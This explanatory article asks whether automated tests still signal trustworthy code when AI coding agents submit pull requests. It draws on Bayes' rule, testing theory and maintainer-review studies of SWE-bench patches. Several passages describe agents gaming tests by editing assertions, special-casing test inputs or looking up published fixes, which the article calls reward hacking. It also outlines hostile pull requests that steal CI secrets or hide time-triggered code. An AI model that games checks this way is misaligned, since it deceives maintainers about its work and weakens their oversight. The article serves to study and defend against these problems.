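# Whether automated tests remain reliable trust signals when AI agents submit code

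## Pull requests, automated checks and coding agents

Automated tests are small programs that run a piece of software and compare what it does with what its developers expect. Large software projects keep hundreds or thousands of them and run them on every proposed change before a person decides whether to accept it. A change that passes gets a green tick, which developers treat as a reason to trust it. Some take the tick to mean that the change is worth reading, while others accept the change with very little reading. This habit formed when people wrote the changes. Since early 2025, AI systems called coding agents have written and submitted a fast-growing share of them, and these agents can run the same tests any number of times before submitting a change.

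### One bug fix, from report to merge

Suppose an open-source program reads spreadsheets of weather readings and prints the average of each column. A user reports that it crashes when a column is empty. The program adds up the readings and divides by how many there are, so an empty column makes it divide by zero.

The code is hosted on GitHub in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. Anyone can read it, but only the maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes, can alter it. A volunteer who wants to fix the crash therefore works in a fork, her own copy of the repository. She adds two lines that return 0 if the column has no readings. She also adds a test that passes an empty column to the averaging function and asserts that the answer equals 0. This assertion is the test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour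 is right. She saves her edits as a commit, a labelled set of changes, and opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the project's main code.

The pull request sets off continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of every proposed change. The workflow, a file in the repository, lists the commands CI runs, the events that start them and the permissions they run with. A typical workflow starts a fresh virtual machine, copies the proposed code onto it, installs the other software the program needs and runs the tests. Some workflows also publish releases, which requires a secret (a password, key or token that the project stores for CI to use). Each command returns a number when it ends, zero for success and anything else for failure. CI uses these numbers to produce the checks, the individual tests or analyses that appear on the pull request as passed or failed.

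The volunteer's checks all pass. A maintainer then reviews the change by reading the altered lines and perhaps asking for more work, and either declines it or merges it into the main code. A merged change reaches the program's users in the next release. In the year to 30 September 2026, GitHub's users merged 1.3 billion pull requests, and its CI service, GitHub Actions, ran 45.4 billion jobs, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

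### What a green check means

Strictly, a green check means only that specific commands, run on one version of the code in one environment, reported no failure.

The checks run only the commands the workflow lists, so the tick can still be green if the workflow leaves out the slow tests or someone has marked a troublesome test to be skipped. They usually run on the proposed change combined with the main code as it stood at that moment, and another merge an hour later can break the combination. The environment may be a clean Linux machine with one particular release of each library, so a pass there doesn't show that the code works on an old Windows laptop. Apart from crashes, a test can report a failure only where its oracle makes a comparison, so a test that calls a function without checking the result will pass whenever the function does not crash.

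The average of no readings is not 0, but after the weather fix, a station whose thermometer broke in January would appear in the table with a believable January average of 0 degrees. The original crash was at least noticeable. The maintainers would probably have wanted a blank cell or an error message, but the volunteer made the same mistake in the code and the test, so the test passes. This is a false pass, meaning a faulty or unacceptable change that passes every check. Passing checks can show that a change solves the right problem only if somebody has already written down, correctly, what the right solution does.

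A tick also does not mean that the next volunteer will be able to follow the code, since tangled code passes as easily as clear code. It does not rule out hidden behaviour. A line that copies users' files to a stranger's server, but only after next June, will pass every test that runs before then. Nor is a tick evidence that the author is honest, because CI runs the same commands for a contributor of ten years' standing and for someone who has spent months working up to sabotage.

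The effort of contributing used to give maintainers some help on these points. A stranger who had traced a crash to a division by zero and written a test for it had probably understood something about the program. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes this effort as a natural, if imperfect, filter that selected for people who had engaged with the project. The same post observes that anyone can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as much work as before. A passing check therefore comes with less supporting evidence than it used to.

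### What a coding agent does

A coding agent takes on a whole task, whereas earlier AI coding tools completed a line or a block while a programmer typed. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to pursue a given goal.

An ordinary program called the harness runs the loop. It sends the model the task description and a list of tools. The model's reply may include a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools, such as to open a file, change some lines or run a command. The harness extracts the request and, if the settings require it, asks the user for permission. It then carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's reply indicates that the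 task is complete.

An agent told to fix the weather bug and make sure the tests pass might search for the averaging function, add the guard against empty columns, run the tests, read an error message about a misspelt name, correct the name and run the tests again. If no test covers empty columns, it may write one. It may then commit the change and open the pull request itself. How much of this a person sees depends on the configuration. Some developers approve every action. Others let the harness accept everything, and Robbes and colleagues mention careful developers who leave agents unattended in this way because they have isolated environments and extensive test suites.

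A coding agent can use tests to guide its work before the same tests appear on the pull request as evidence about the result. Because the agent can keep revising rejected code until it passes, a pass is weaker evidence that the code is good. Human programmers also rerun tests until they pass, but they do it more slowly and usually know things about the program's purpose that the tests don't cover.

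The loop can also miss tests that pass but are no longer relevant. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues of three agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode. The agents repaired tests that failed. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the behaviour the change was meant to produce, because failures drive the loop and these tests gave the agents none to respond to. This was a benchmark, and in real projects a developer may be there to notice such tests.

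### How widely people use agents, and how able they are

Coding agents often leave traces in a repository, such as instruction files for the agent, co-author lines in commits and pull requests from named bot accounts. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted coding agents as of 21 February 2026. The lower figure counts projects with visible traces, and the higher one adds an estimate of hidden use, since users can switch most traces off. Many projects with instruction files show no sign of agents in their commits. To get the higher figure, the researchers assumed that agent use is hidden at the same rate in projects without such files.

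The share of GitHub projects using coding agents is rising. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates it at 15 to 19% for mid-October 2025. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), repeated the search in April 2026 and found 26.46 to 32.89% among the older projects and 71.83 to 76.15% among 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. Each of the newer projects had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, so they were not throwaway experiments. But many were themselves tools for AI agents, so the higher figure partly reflects AI enthusiasts building tools for each other.

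A trace shows that someone used an agent, but very little about how much. A better measure of that is the share of pull requests started by agents, which GitHub publishes in its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). Rojas reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so the true share is higher. About 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, which tends to leave reviewers with more to check.

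These totals generally include private repositories (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026), and they measure activity rather than quality. Open-source projects that other software depends on seem to have adopted agents more slowly. In a million repositories of critical open-source software, AI World (2026) found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. The count stops just before the acceleration that GitHub dates to around June, so the 10% figure is probably well out of date.

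Agents' ability is usually measured by their time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, most often 50%. The best models' 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and analysts describe its growth by its doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

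The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the human experts need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

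This uncertainty matters little for the weather bug, a two-line fix well within even the March 2025 horizon. A bigger problem for pull requests is that a time horizon counts successes, which requires a way to tell success from failure, and much of what maintainers want from a change has no such test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch's tasks differed from METR's, so the trial does not isolate what a count of successes leaves out, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with a long time horizon will produce acceptable work.

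### Three questions about a passed check

Whether automated tests remain reliable signals of trust is really three questions, and a project can be safe on one and exposed on another.

One question is whether passing the tests still indicates good code. Even when the agent has honestly tried to fix the bug and the tests are the project's own, a change that passes may be wrong, or a maintainer may refuse to merge it. The answer depends on how often this happens.

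A test's reliability also depends on whether the submitter can change it. A pull request may change the tests along with the code, and CI ordinarily runs the changed versions. Suppose the weather program had an older test that expected an error message for an empty column. The volunteer's fix would make that test fail, and the volunteer could then get a green tick by either correcting the fix or editing the test to expect 0. Either may be legitimate, because expectations do change. But an agent instructed to make the tests pass has a reason to edit the test, since that is quicker, and the list of checks looks the same either way.

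The last question is whether it is safe to run the check at all. CI has to execute a stranger's code to test it, and test files are programs too. If the workflow gives the machine a secret or permission to write to the repository, code in a hostile pull request can try to steal the secret or misuse the permission. Attackers have already done this, and it can work even if the tests fail.

Projects have three main safeguards. Automated tests take little effort to run and compare a change's behaviour with written expectations in the same way every time. Human reviewers can consider whether a change is the right one, but this takes their time. Restricted permissions limit what a change, a workflow or an agent can reach, so a bad one does less damage even if nobody detects it. Test results come too late to stop an attack on the automation that runs the tests, so the project has to set the permissions,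 or have someone read the change, before the first command runs.

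## The theory of when a passed test is evidence

A maintainer looking at a green check wants to know how likely the change is to be good, meaning correct and acceptable to the project. That depends partly on the tests and partly on how many of the submitted changes were good in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

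P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(pass | good) × P(good) + P(pass | bad) × P(bad)]

The left side is the probability that a change is good, given that it passed. The part before the division sign is the share of all submissions that are good and pass, and the part in square brackets is the share that pass, good or bad. If good and bad changes pass equally often, the pass rates cancel out and the formula gives P(good), which the maintainer knew before running the tests. A pass is evidence that a change is good only to the extent that good changes pass more often than bad ones.

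In a hypothetical project, 60% of submissions are good, and tests pass 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 submissions, 570 good ones and 80 bad ones pass, so a submission that passes has an 88% chance of being good. The table changes one assumption at a time, then two together.

| Assumption changed | Submissions that are good | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Passing ones that are good |
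|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| Tests often fail good changes by accident | 60% | 70% | 20% | 84% |
| Five tries at a wrong patch | 60% | 95% | 67% | 68% |
| Fewer good submissions | 30% | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| Five tries and fewer good submissions | 30% | 95% | 67% | 38% |

The rows with five tries describe a submitter who has no correct solution, tries up to five wrong patches and submits the first that passes. If each patch has an independent 20% chance of passing, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the submitter gets a pass 67% of the time. With twenty tries, the submitter almost always gets a pass, and a change that passes has a 59% chance of being good, slightly below the maintainer's initial estimate of 60%. Tests that fail good changes by accident waste contributors' time but weaken a pass as evidence much less.

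Agents clearly make retries easier, but the formula doesn't show whether they also lower the share of good submissions. An able agent with a clear task may well submit better changes than the average volunteer, in which case the 60% figure should go up.

### When tries are not independent

The 67% figure assumes that wrong patches pass or fail independently, but several wrong patches often come from one misreading of the task. Suppose, at the extreme, that the tests never catch the misreading in a fifth of tasks and always catch it in the rest. The chance that a wrong patch gets through is then 20% whether the agent has one try or five, and a patch that passes is still 88% likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how far off the independence assumption can be, using correct answers to maths problems. A small language model solved the average problem in 27% of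 tries. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. Calculating from the model's actual success rate on each problem gives 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128.

Feedback has the opposite effect, because an agent reads the error message from a failed test before writing the next patch and can tailor that patch to the test. Its chance of passing may then climb well above 20% per try. With effects in both directions, the chance of passing within five tries could be above or below 67%.

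Iyengar also gives an exact formula for an agent that makes N attempts at one task and randomly picks one that passes the tests to submit. If *a* is the chance that a single attempt is correct and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes, the agent submits a correct solution with probability (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). This probability approaches a/s as N grows, but never exceeds it. With the invented project's pass rates and a 60% chance that each attempt is correct, a/s is 88%.

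Retrying a single task leaves the reliability of an accepted attempt at 88%. The table shows a fall to 68% because it mixes tasks the submitter can solve with tasks the submitter can't. Retries produce extra passes mainly on the tasks the submitter can't solve, where everything the tests accept is wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same pattern. When it included a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with free computing. For a weak model, the best number could be zero if the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the benefit of a right one. The models date from 2024, but the argument applies whenever tests sometimes accept wrong code.

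The share of bad changes that pass also depends on which model wrote them. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass a fixed set of tests more often than weaker models' wrong programs, presumably because they are closer to correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from weaker models are more often wrong. By Bayes' rule, both findings can hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If correct programs pass 95% of the time, about 11% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. A maintainer can therefore trust the strong model's passes more, even though the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

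### Where the expected answer comes from

The formula depends on somebody being able to tell good behaviour from bad. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. This is fairly easy for most columns in the weather program, since anyone can work out an average by hand. But no calculation gives the answer for the empty column, so somebody has to decide what users should see, and the volunteer's test recorded the wrong decision.

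Even a perfect oracle checks only the inputs someone tries. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. It could perform 2⁵⁴ different multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, testing every one does prove it correct, but few pull requests can be tested this way.

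Dijkstra's point is compatible with the 88% because he was asking for certainty, and a pass can raise a probability without reaching it. But he also noted that if a program has N parts, each correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. If a project merges twenty changes, each with an independent 88% chance of being good, the chance that all twenty are good is about 8%.

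More tests raise confidence only while they can still separate good programs from bad ones. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) gives a short proof of this. It considers all the programs an agent might write that give the same result as a correct one on every available test. Passing those tests doesn't change the proportion of bad programs in that group. If a quarter of the group is bad, no finite number of such tests can raise confidence above 75%. For example, the group includes programs that work correctly now but will copy users' files to a stranger next June.

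### When the submitter writes the tests

Because the volunteer made the same mistake in her code and her test, the test added no evidence that 0 was right. It would have failed only if she had mistyped what she meant to write. An agent that writes a fix and then a test for it is in the same position, and it can do this hundreds of times a day.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect in 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had a language model write tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, asserted the faulty behaviour, so they would fail once somebody fixed the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault.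 Most of the others gave the same result with or without it.

The faults were artificial, so these percentages won't carry over exactly to real mistakes, but the reason for the imbalance probably will. Test-writing tools usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and they repair or discard the rest. A test that exposes a fault fails on the faulty code, so the tool throws it away. The researchers had to save failing tests specially to count any. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code, so a contributor who fixed the fault would get a failing check.

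A false belief also affects which inputs a test author thinks to try. In *Verification Trap* (2026), researchers falsely told models that a program's input lists would always be sorted. The models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, which would have exposed code that relied on the claim. An irrelevant statement in the prompt did not have this effect.

Asking a different model to do the checking helps only if it makes different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models acting as judges of answers to maths problems, and a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one hardly helped there, though it did help on a set of hard science questions. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (2026) analyses a method that uses generated tests to choose among generated programs. It likewise distinguishes stronger agreement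 between the programs and tests from stronger evidence that the chosen program is correct.

Generated tests can also be wrong. *CVeDRL* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive, under simplified assumptions, how reliable a test must be for a pass to raise confidence in the code. The probability that the test's assertion is valid must exceed 1 ÷ (1 + average coverage), where coverage is the share of the code's paths that the tests exercise. At 80% coverage the threshold is 56%, which is not demanding, but the derivation does not cover cases where the test and the program share the same mistake.

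What a model reads before writing a test strongly affects what the test checks. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) compared oracles for 24 Java repositories and found that language models mainly captured what the code did, rather than what its developers wanted. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, hid the code and gave models only a written requirement. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program, although accuracy varied a lot between bugs and between models. A project can therefore make its tests somewhat more independent of the code by having one agent write them from the issue report before another writes the fix, provided the report describes what should happen.

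### Tests as a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A test suite measures, roughly, whether a change does what the maintainers want. If contributors write code to serve its purpose and run the tests afterwards, their mistakes are unrelated to what the tests cover, so the tests catch a fair share of them. But if the goal is to pass, searching for a patch that passes makes the remaining mistakes more likely to be ones the tests miss. This happens even without cheating, such as when a contributor tries five patches and keeps the one that passes.

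Developers of AI models apply the same pressure earlier, by rewarding a model during training when its code passes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, treats every test as a proxy for human intent that can fail in two ways. An ordinary false pass comes from a gap in the tests, whereas in reward hacking the agent actively exploits a loophole, for instance by editing the tests or looking up the published fix. The paper calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective. That seems too strong for any particular model, since the paper's own monitoring suppressed most of the behaviour it targeted. The milder claim that a fixed set of tests becomes a worse guide as the models trained on it improve is easier to accept.

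### What a pull request used to cost

Economists have a theory of when effort, such as the work that once went into a pull request, is evidence about the person who made it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) argued that a qualification anyone may choose to acquire helps employers distinguish able applicants from less able ones only if the able ones can acquire it more easily.

In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and pay 1 for each unit of education, while more productive workers are worth 2 and pay half as much per unit. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers find it worth reaching. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though education in the example makes nobody more productive.

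A working bug fix with a test was a signal of this kind. Someone who understood the program could produce one in an evening, while someone who didn't might have needed weeks. The signal fails when both groups need the same effort, because any requirement that deters one group then deters the other. An agent that turns a one-line request into a tidy pull request brings them close to equal. If AI only cut everyone's effort to a tenth, a requirement ten times as demanding would separate the groups just as well.

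The clearest measurements come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs there. Before language models were common, tailoring an application one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job, but afterwards it no longer predicted completion. In a simulated market without the signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the site introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored cover letters and replies from employers fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead.

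Unlike a cover letter, a pull request can be tested, so it still offers some evidence when AI writes it. But Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source communities at GitHub, reports that clean code and a fast turnaround have likewise become weaker evidence that a contributor put time into understanding the project. Reviewers have begun looking for signals that still take effort to produce. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), respondents judging a newcomer's AI-written pull request emphasized visible participation in the review over reputation alone. That signal may not last either, because an agent can answer review comments.

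In Bayes' rule, this signal affects P(good), the share of good changes among those submitted. Losing it could move a project from the 60% rows of the table towards the 30% rows, even if its tests stay the same. The loss also has a benefit, because the effort once needed to submit a change kept people out, as GitHub acknowledges, and some of them had good changes to offer.

### Careless, test-optimizing and hostile submitters

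A careless submitter wants the change to be good but forwards whatever the agent produced once it passes the tests. This is probably the most common problem, if GitHub is right that most contributors act in good faith. Carelessness lowers P(good) because we can no longer assume that someone who understood the problem has vouched for the change. The project's tests still catch mistakes in the change at the usual rate, unless the agent also wrote the tests or kept retrying until they passed.

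A test-optimizing submitter, more often an agent than a person, treats passing the tests as the task. It may add a special case for the one input a test uses, or change the assertion. We can then no longer assume that the tests reject most bad changes, because the submitter has shaped its bad changes to pass. If such changes pass as often as good ones, the 88% in the invented project drops back to 60%.

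A hostile submitter has good reason to submit a real fix with something harmful hidden inside. This breaks the assumption that bad changes behave differently from good ones while the tests run. Suppose one submission in 1,000 to the invented project is hostile, and hostile changes pass as often as good ones. The hostile share rises to about 1.5 in 1,000 among the changes that pass, because the tests remove many of the honest mistakes and leave the attacks. An attacker may also break the assumption that running the tests is harmless, which is not part of Bayes' rule.

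### Stronger checks and their limits

Agents write tests as quickly as they write patches, so a project can use them to strengthen its test suite. If extra tests cut the share of bad changes that pass from 20% to 5%, a change that passes in the invented project has a 97% chance of being good. If agents get five independent tries at a wrong patch, the chance is still 86%, nearly as high as with the original tests and no retries. Even if only 30% of submissions were good, the chance after five tries would be 64%, compared with 38% under the original tests. A few established testing methods offer more than simply adding example tests.

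Hidden tests, which the submitter cannot read, deal directly with Goodhart's law because an agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. Stroebl and colleagues used larger hidden test sets to expose faulty programs that had passed the visible ones. But open-source projects normally publish their tests, so a maintainer would have to keep some on a private machine. An honest contributor whose code failed those tests would get little explanation. Each result also reveals something about the hidden tests, so a submitter who can try often enough will gradually learn what they check.

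In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs in search of one that breaks it. Some useful rules compare two runs of the program. This is called metamorphic testing, and Barr and colleagues list it among the ways to automate oracles. For example, if every reading in a column goes up by 10 degrees, the average should go up by 10 degrees. Nobody needs to know the correct average to check this. The volunteer's fix breaks the rule on an empty column, where the answer is 0 both times, so the tool could have found her mistake without anyone thinking of broken thermometers. A person would still have to decide what the program should do instead, and might exempt empty columns from the rule. A rule also checks less than an exact answer does, since a program that returned the median instead of the average would obey this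 one. And random inputs seldom hit a rare trigger, such as one particular date.

Mutation testing checks the tests by running them on many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault (a mutant), such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The share of mutants that pass all the tests gives a rough estimate of P(pass | bad) for small faults, which is the hardest number to know in the invented example. Some mutants, however, behave exactly like the original, so no test can or should catch them, and no general procedure can identify them all. To work around this, Charoosaei and colleagues asked a language model to write a test that distinguished each mutant from the original, and discarded any mutant for which the model failed. Mutation testing also treats the existing code as correct. If a mutant changed the volunteer's "return 0" to "return 1", her test would get full marks for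 catching it, even though 0 is the wrong answer.

A machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence. A developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI model writes a proof that the program does it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as verifiers with no false passes, whereas *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests can wrongly accept and wrongly reject programs. With no false passes, the ceiling in Iyengar's formula rises to 100%, and retrying does no harm beyond the computing time it uses. *Skeleton Coding* shows that retrying takes less computing time if the checker can check each part of a program separately. If a program has ten parts and each independently comes out right half the time, an agent needs an average of 1,024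 attempts to get the whole program right at once, but an average of 20 attempts in total if it can redo each part alone.

Dijkstra favoured proofs for much the same reason, though he admitted that the length of his own proof about a simple loop infuriated him, and he would not have asked programmers to prove every loop they wrote. AI models can do much of this tedious work, and the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Writing the specification is harder to hand over. *The Verification Horizon* argues that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. If the specification called for 0 on an empty column, the volunteer's mistaken code could be proved correct. A proof also covers only the behaviour that the specification mentions. Proving that the averaging function returns the right number does not rule out another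 line in the pull request that copies files to a stranger's server.

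## Experiments that re-judged code which had passed its tests

A project seldom learns how often bad code passed its tests, because nobody rechecks the changes that passed. Researchers can do this by collecting patches that passed a set of tests and judging them again by a stricter standard, such as a maintainer's opinion or a larger set of tests. Most use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 old bug fixes, because AI developers have published many agents' attempts at the same bugs.

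### How an old bug fix becomes a graded task

Each task starts from a merged pull request in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The pull request must have resolved an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, and changed the project's tests. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the merge, but not the human fix or the tests that came with it.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the two groups of tests that grade the result. Fail-to-pass tests failed because of the bug and pass with the human fix. Pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the fix, so a failure means the agent has broken something. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

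If the weather program's fix became a task, the volunteer's test would be the fail-to-pass test. An agent that returned 0 for an empty column would pass, and one that left the cell blank, which the maintainers would probably have preferred, would fail. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with unfair tests when it created the Verified set in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and 500 were kept. Brand and Denain report that about 90% of those would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, that nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites, and that half date from 2020 or earlier.

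### What maintainers made of passing patches

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 issues. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The main comparison uses the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

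The maintainers worked in GitHub and either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in real life. METR mixed the AI patches with 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed, from the style of the code or because they remembered an old fix. It also asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any, and this favoured the AI patches.

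The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had already merged them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable. METR treated the 68% as a measure of how strict and changeable reviewers are, and divided the AI merge rates by it.

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 70 of 100 issues, and maintainers would merge 34 of them. The adjustment divides each score by the score human patches receive. All the human patches pass the tests, so the automated score stays at 70%. Maintainers would merge 68% of the human patches, so the merge score becomes 34 ÷ 0.68, or 50%. The adjustment narrows the gap between the two scores from 36 percentage points to 20.

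In the real data, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and produced a patch that maintainers accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with nearly 70% of the human ones.

Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human patches. The 68% also comes from a sample of only 47, so sampling error alone could put the true human rate anywhere between about 54% and 80%. METR's published margin of error leaves this out, but the adjusted gap would still be between 16 and 29 points. The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest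 figure may reflect one person's standards as much as the project itself.

### Reasons for rejecting patches that passed

METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not fix the issue or had bugs of its own. "Breaks other code" meant it broke something unrelated, and "code quality" covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions.

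Better tests could in principle have caught most of the core failures and most of the breakages, because both concern what the program does. The project's existing tests might have been enough to catch the breakages. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran every test file in the repository on patches from three earlier agents, 7.8% of those that had passed the benchmark now failed.

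Tests that run code mostly can't assess its quality. They don't detect a function that duplicates another, or a fix in the wrong file. A linter, a program that checks formatting and simple style rules, can flag some quality problems automatically.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Sonnet 3.7 passed many more tasks than Sonnet 3.5, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Opus 4 than from Sonnet 3.7, but many of Opus 4's failures were due to quality alone, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. This comparison covers only a few models, but it suggests that the problems maintainers find in a better model's code can be harder for tests to detect.

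In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large repositories. They also often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The human versions of those changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the problem also affects larger changes.

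### First drafts against finished work

METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after comments, so METR does not claim that the models could not produce mergeable patches. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), one active maintainer of LLVM, a compiler toolkit that turns source code into machine instructions, reviewed every agent patch that passed its tests. The tests were far more thorough than in most of SWE-bench, averaging 722 for the affected component, and the agents could run tests up to 25 times. Even so, the maintainer judged only 21% to 42% of the passing patches valid, depending on the model and the agent. The best combination, GPT-5 with an agent built for LLVM, passed the tests on 51.5% of the bugs but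 produced valid fixes for only 20.1%.

But LLVM's own developers got fewer than half of their initial patches for these bugs accepted without a request for further bug fixes. The two standards are not identical, and a single reviewer is weak evidence for either figure. Still, METR's human baseline consisted of finished changes and would probably have been lower if it had used first drafts.

METR's reviewers also had no CI results, because the patches were for old versions of the projects, where CI no longer ran. They had only METR's word that each patch had passed some tests. Without CI, they may have missed faults that a full run would have revealed, or rejected patches for untidiness that a linter would have made the contributor fix before review.

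### The trend, and newer models

METR found only weak evidence that automated scores rose faster than merge rates. The difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if we count only the models that led the field at release. The evidence that automated scores are higher than merge rates is much stronger. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when measured by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when measured by maintainers' decisions.

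The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further with the same merge rates, inferring that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The author compared three trends by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the trend to the other four and checking how well it predicted the missing one. A flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) and METR's gentle slope (0.0129).

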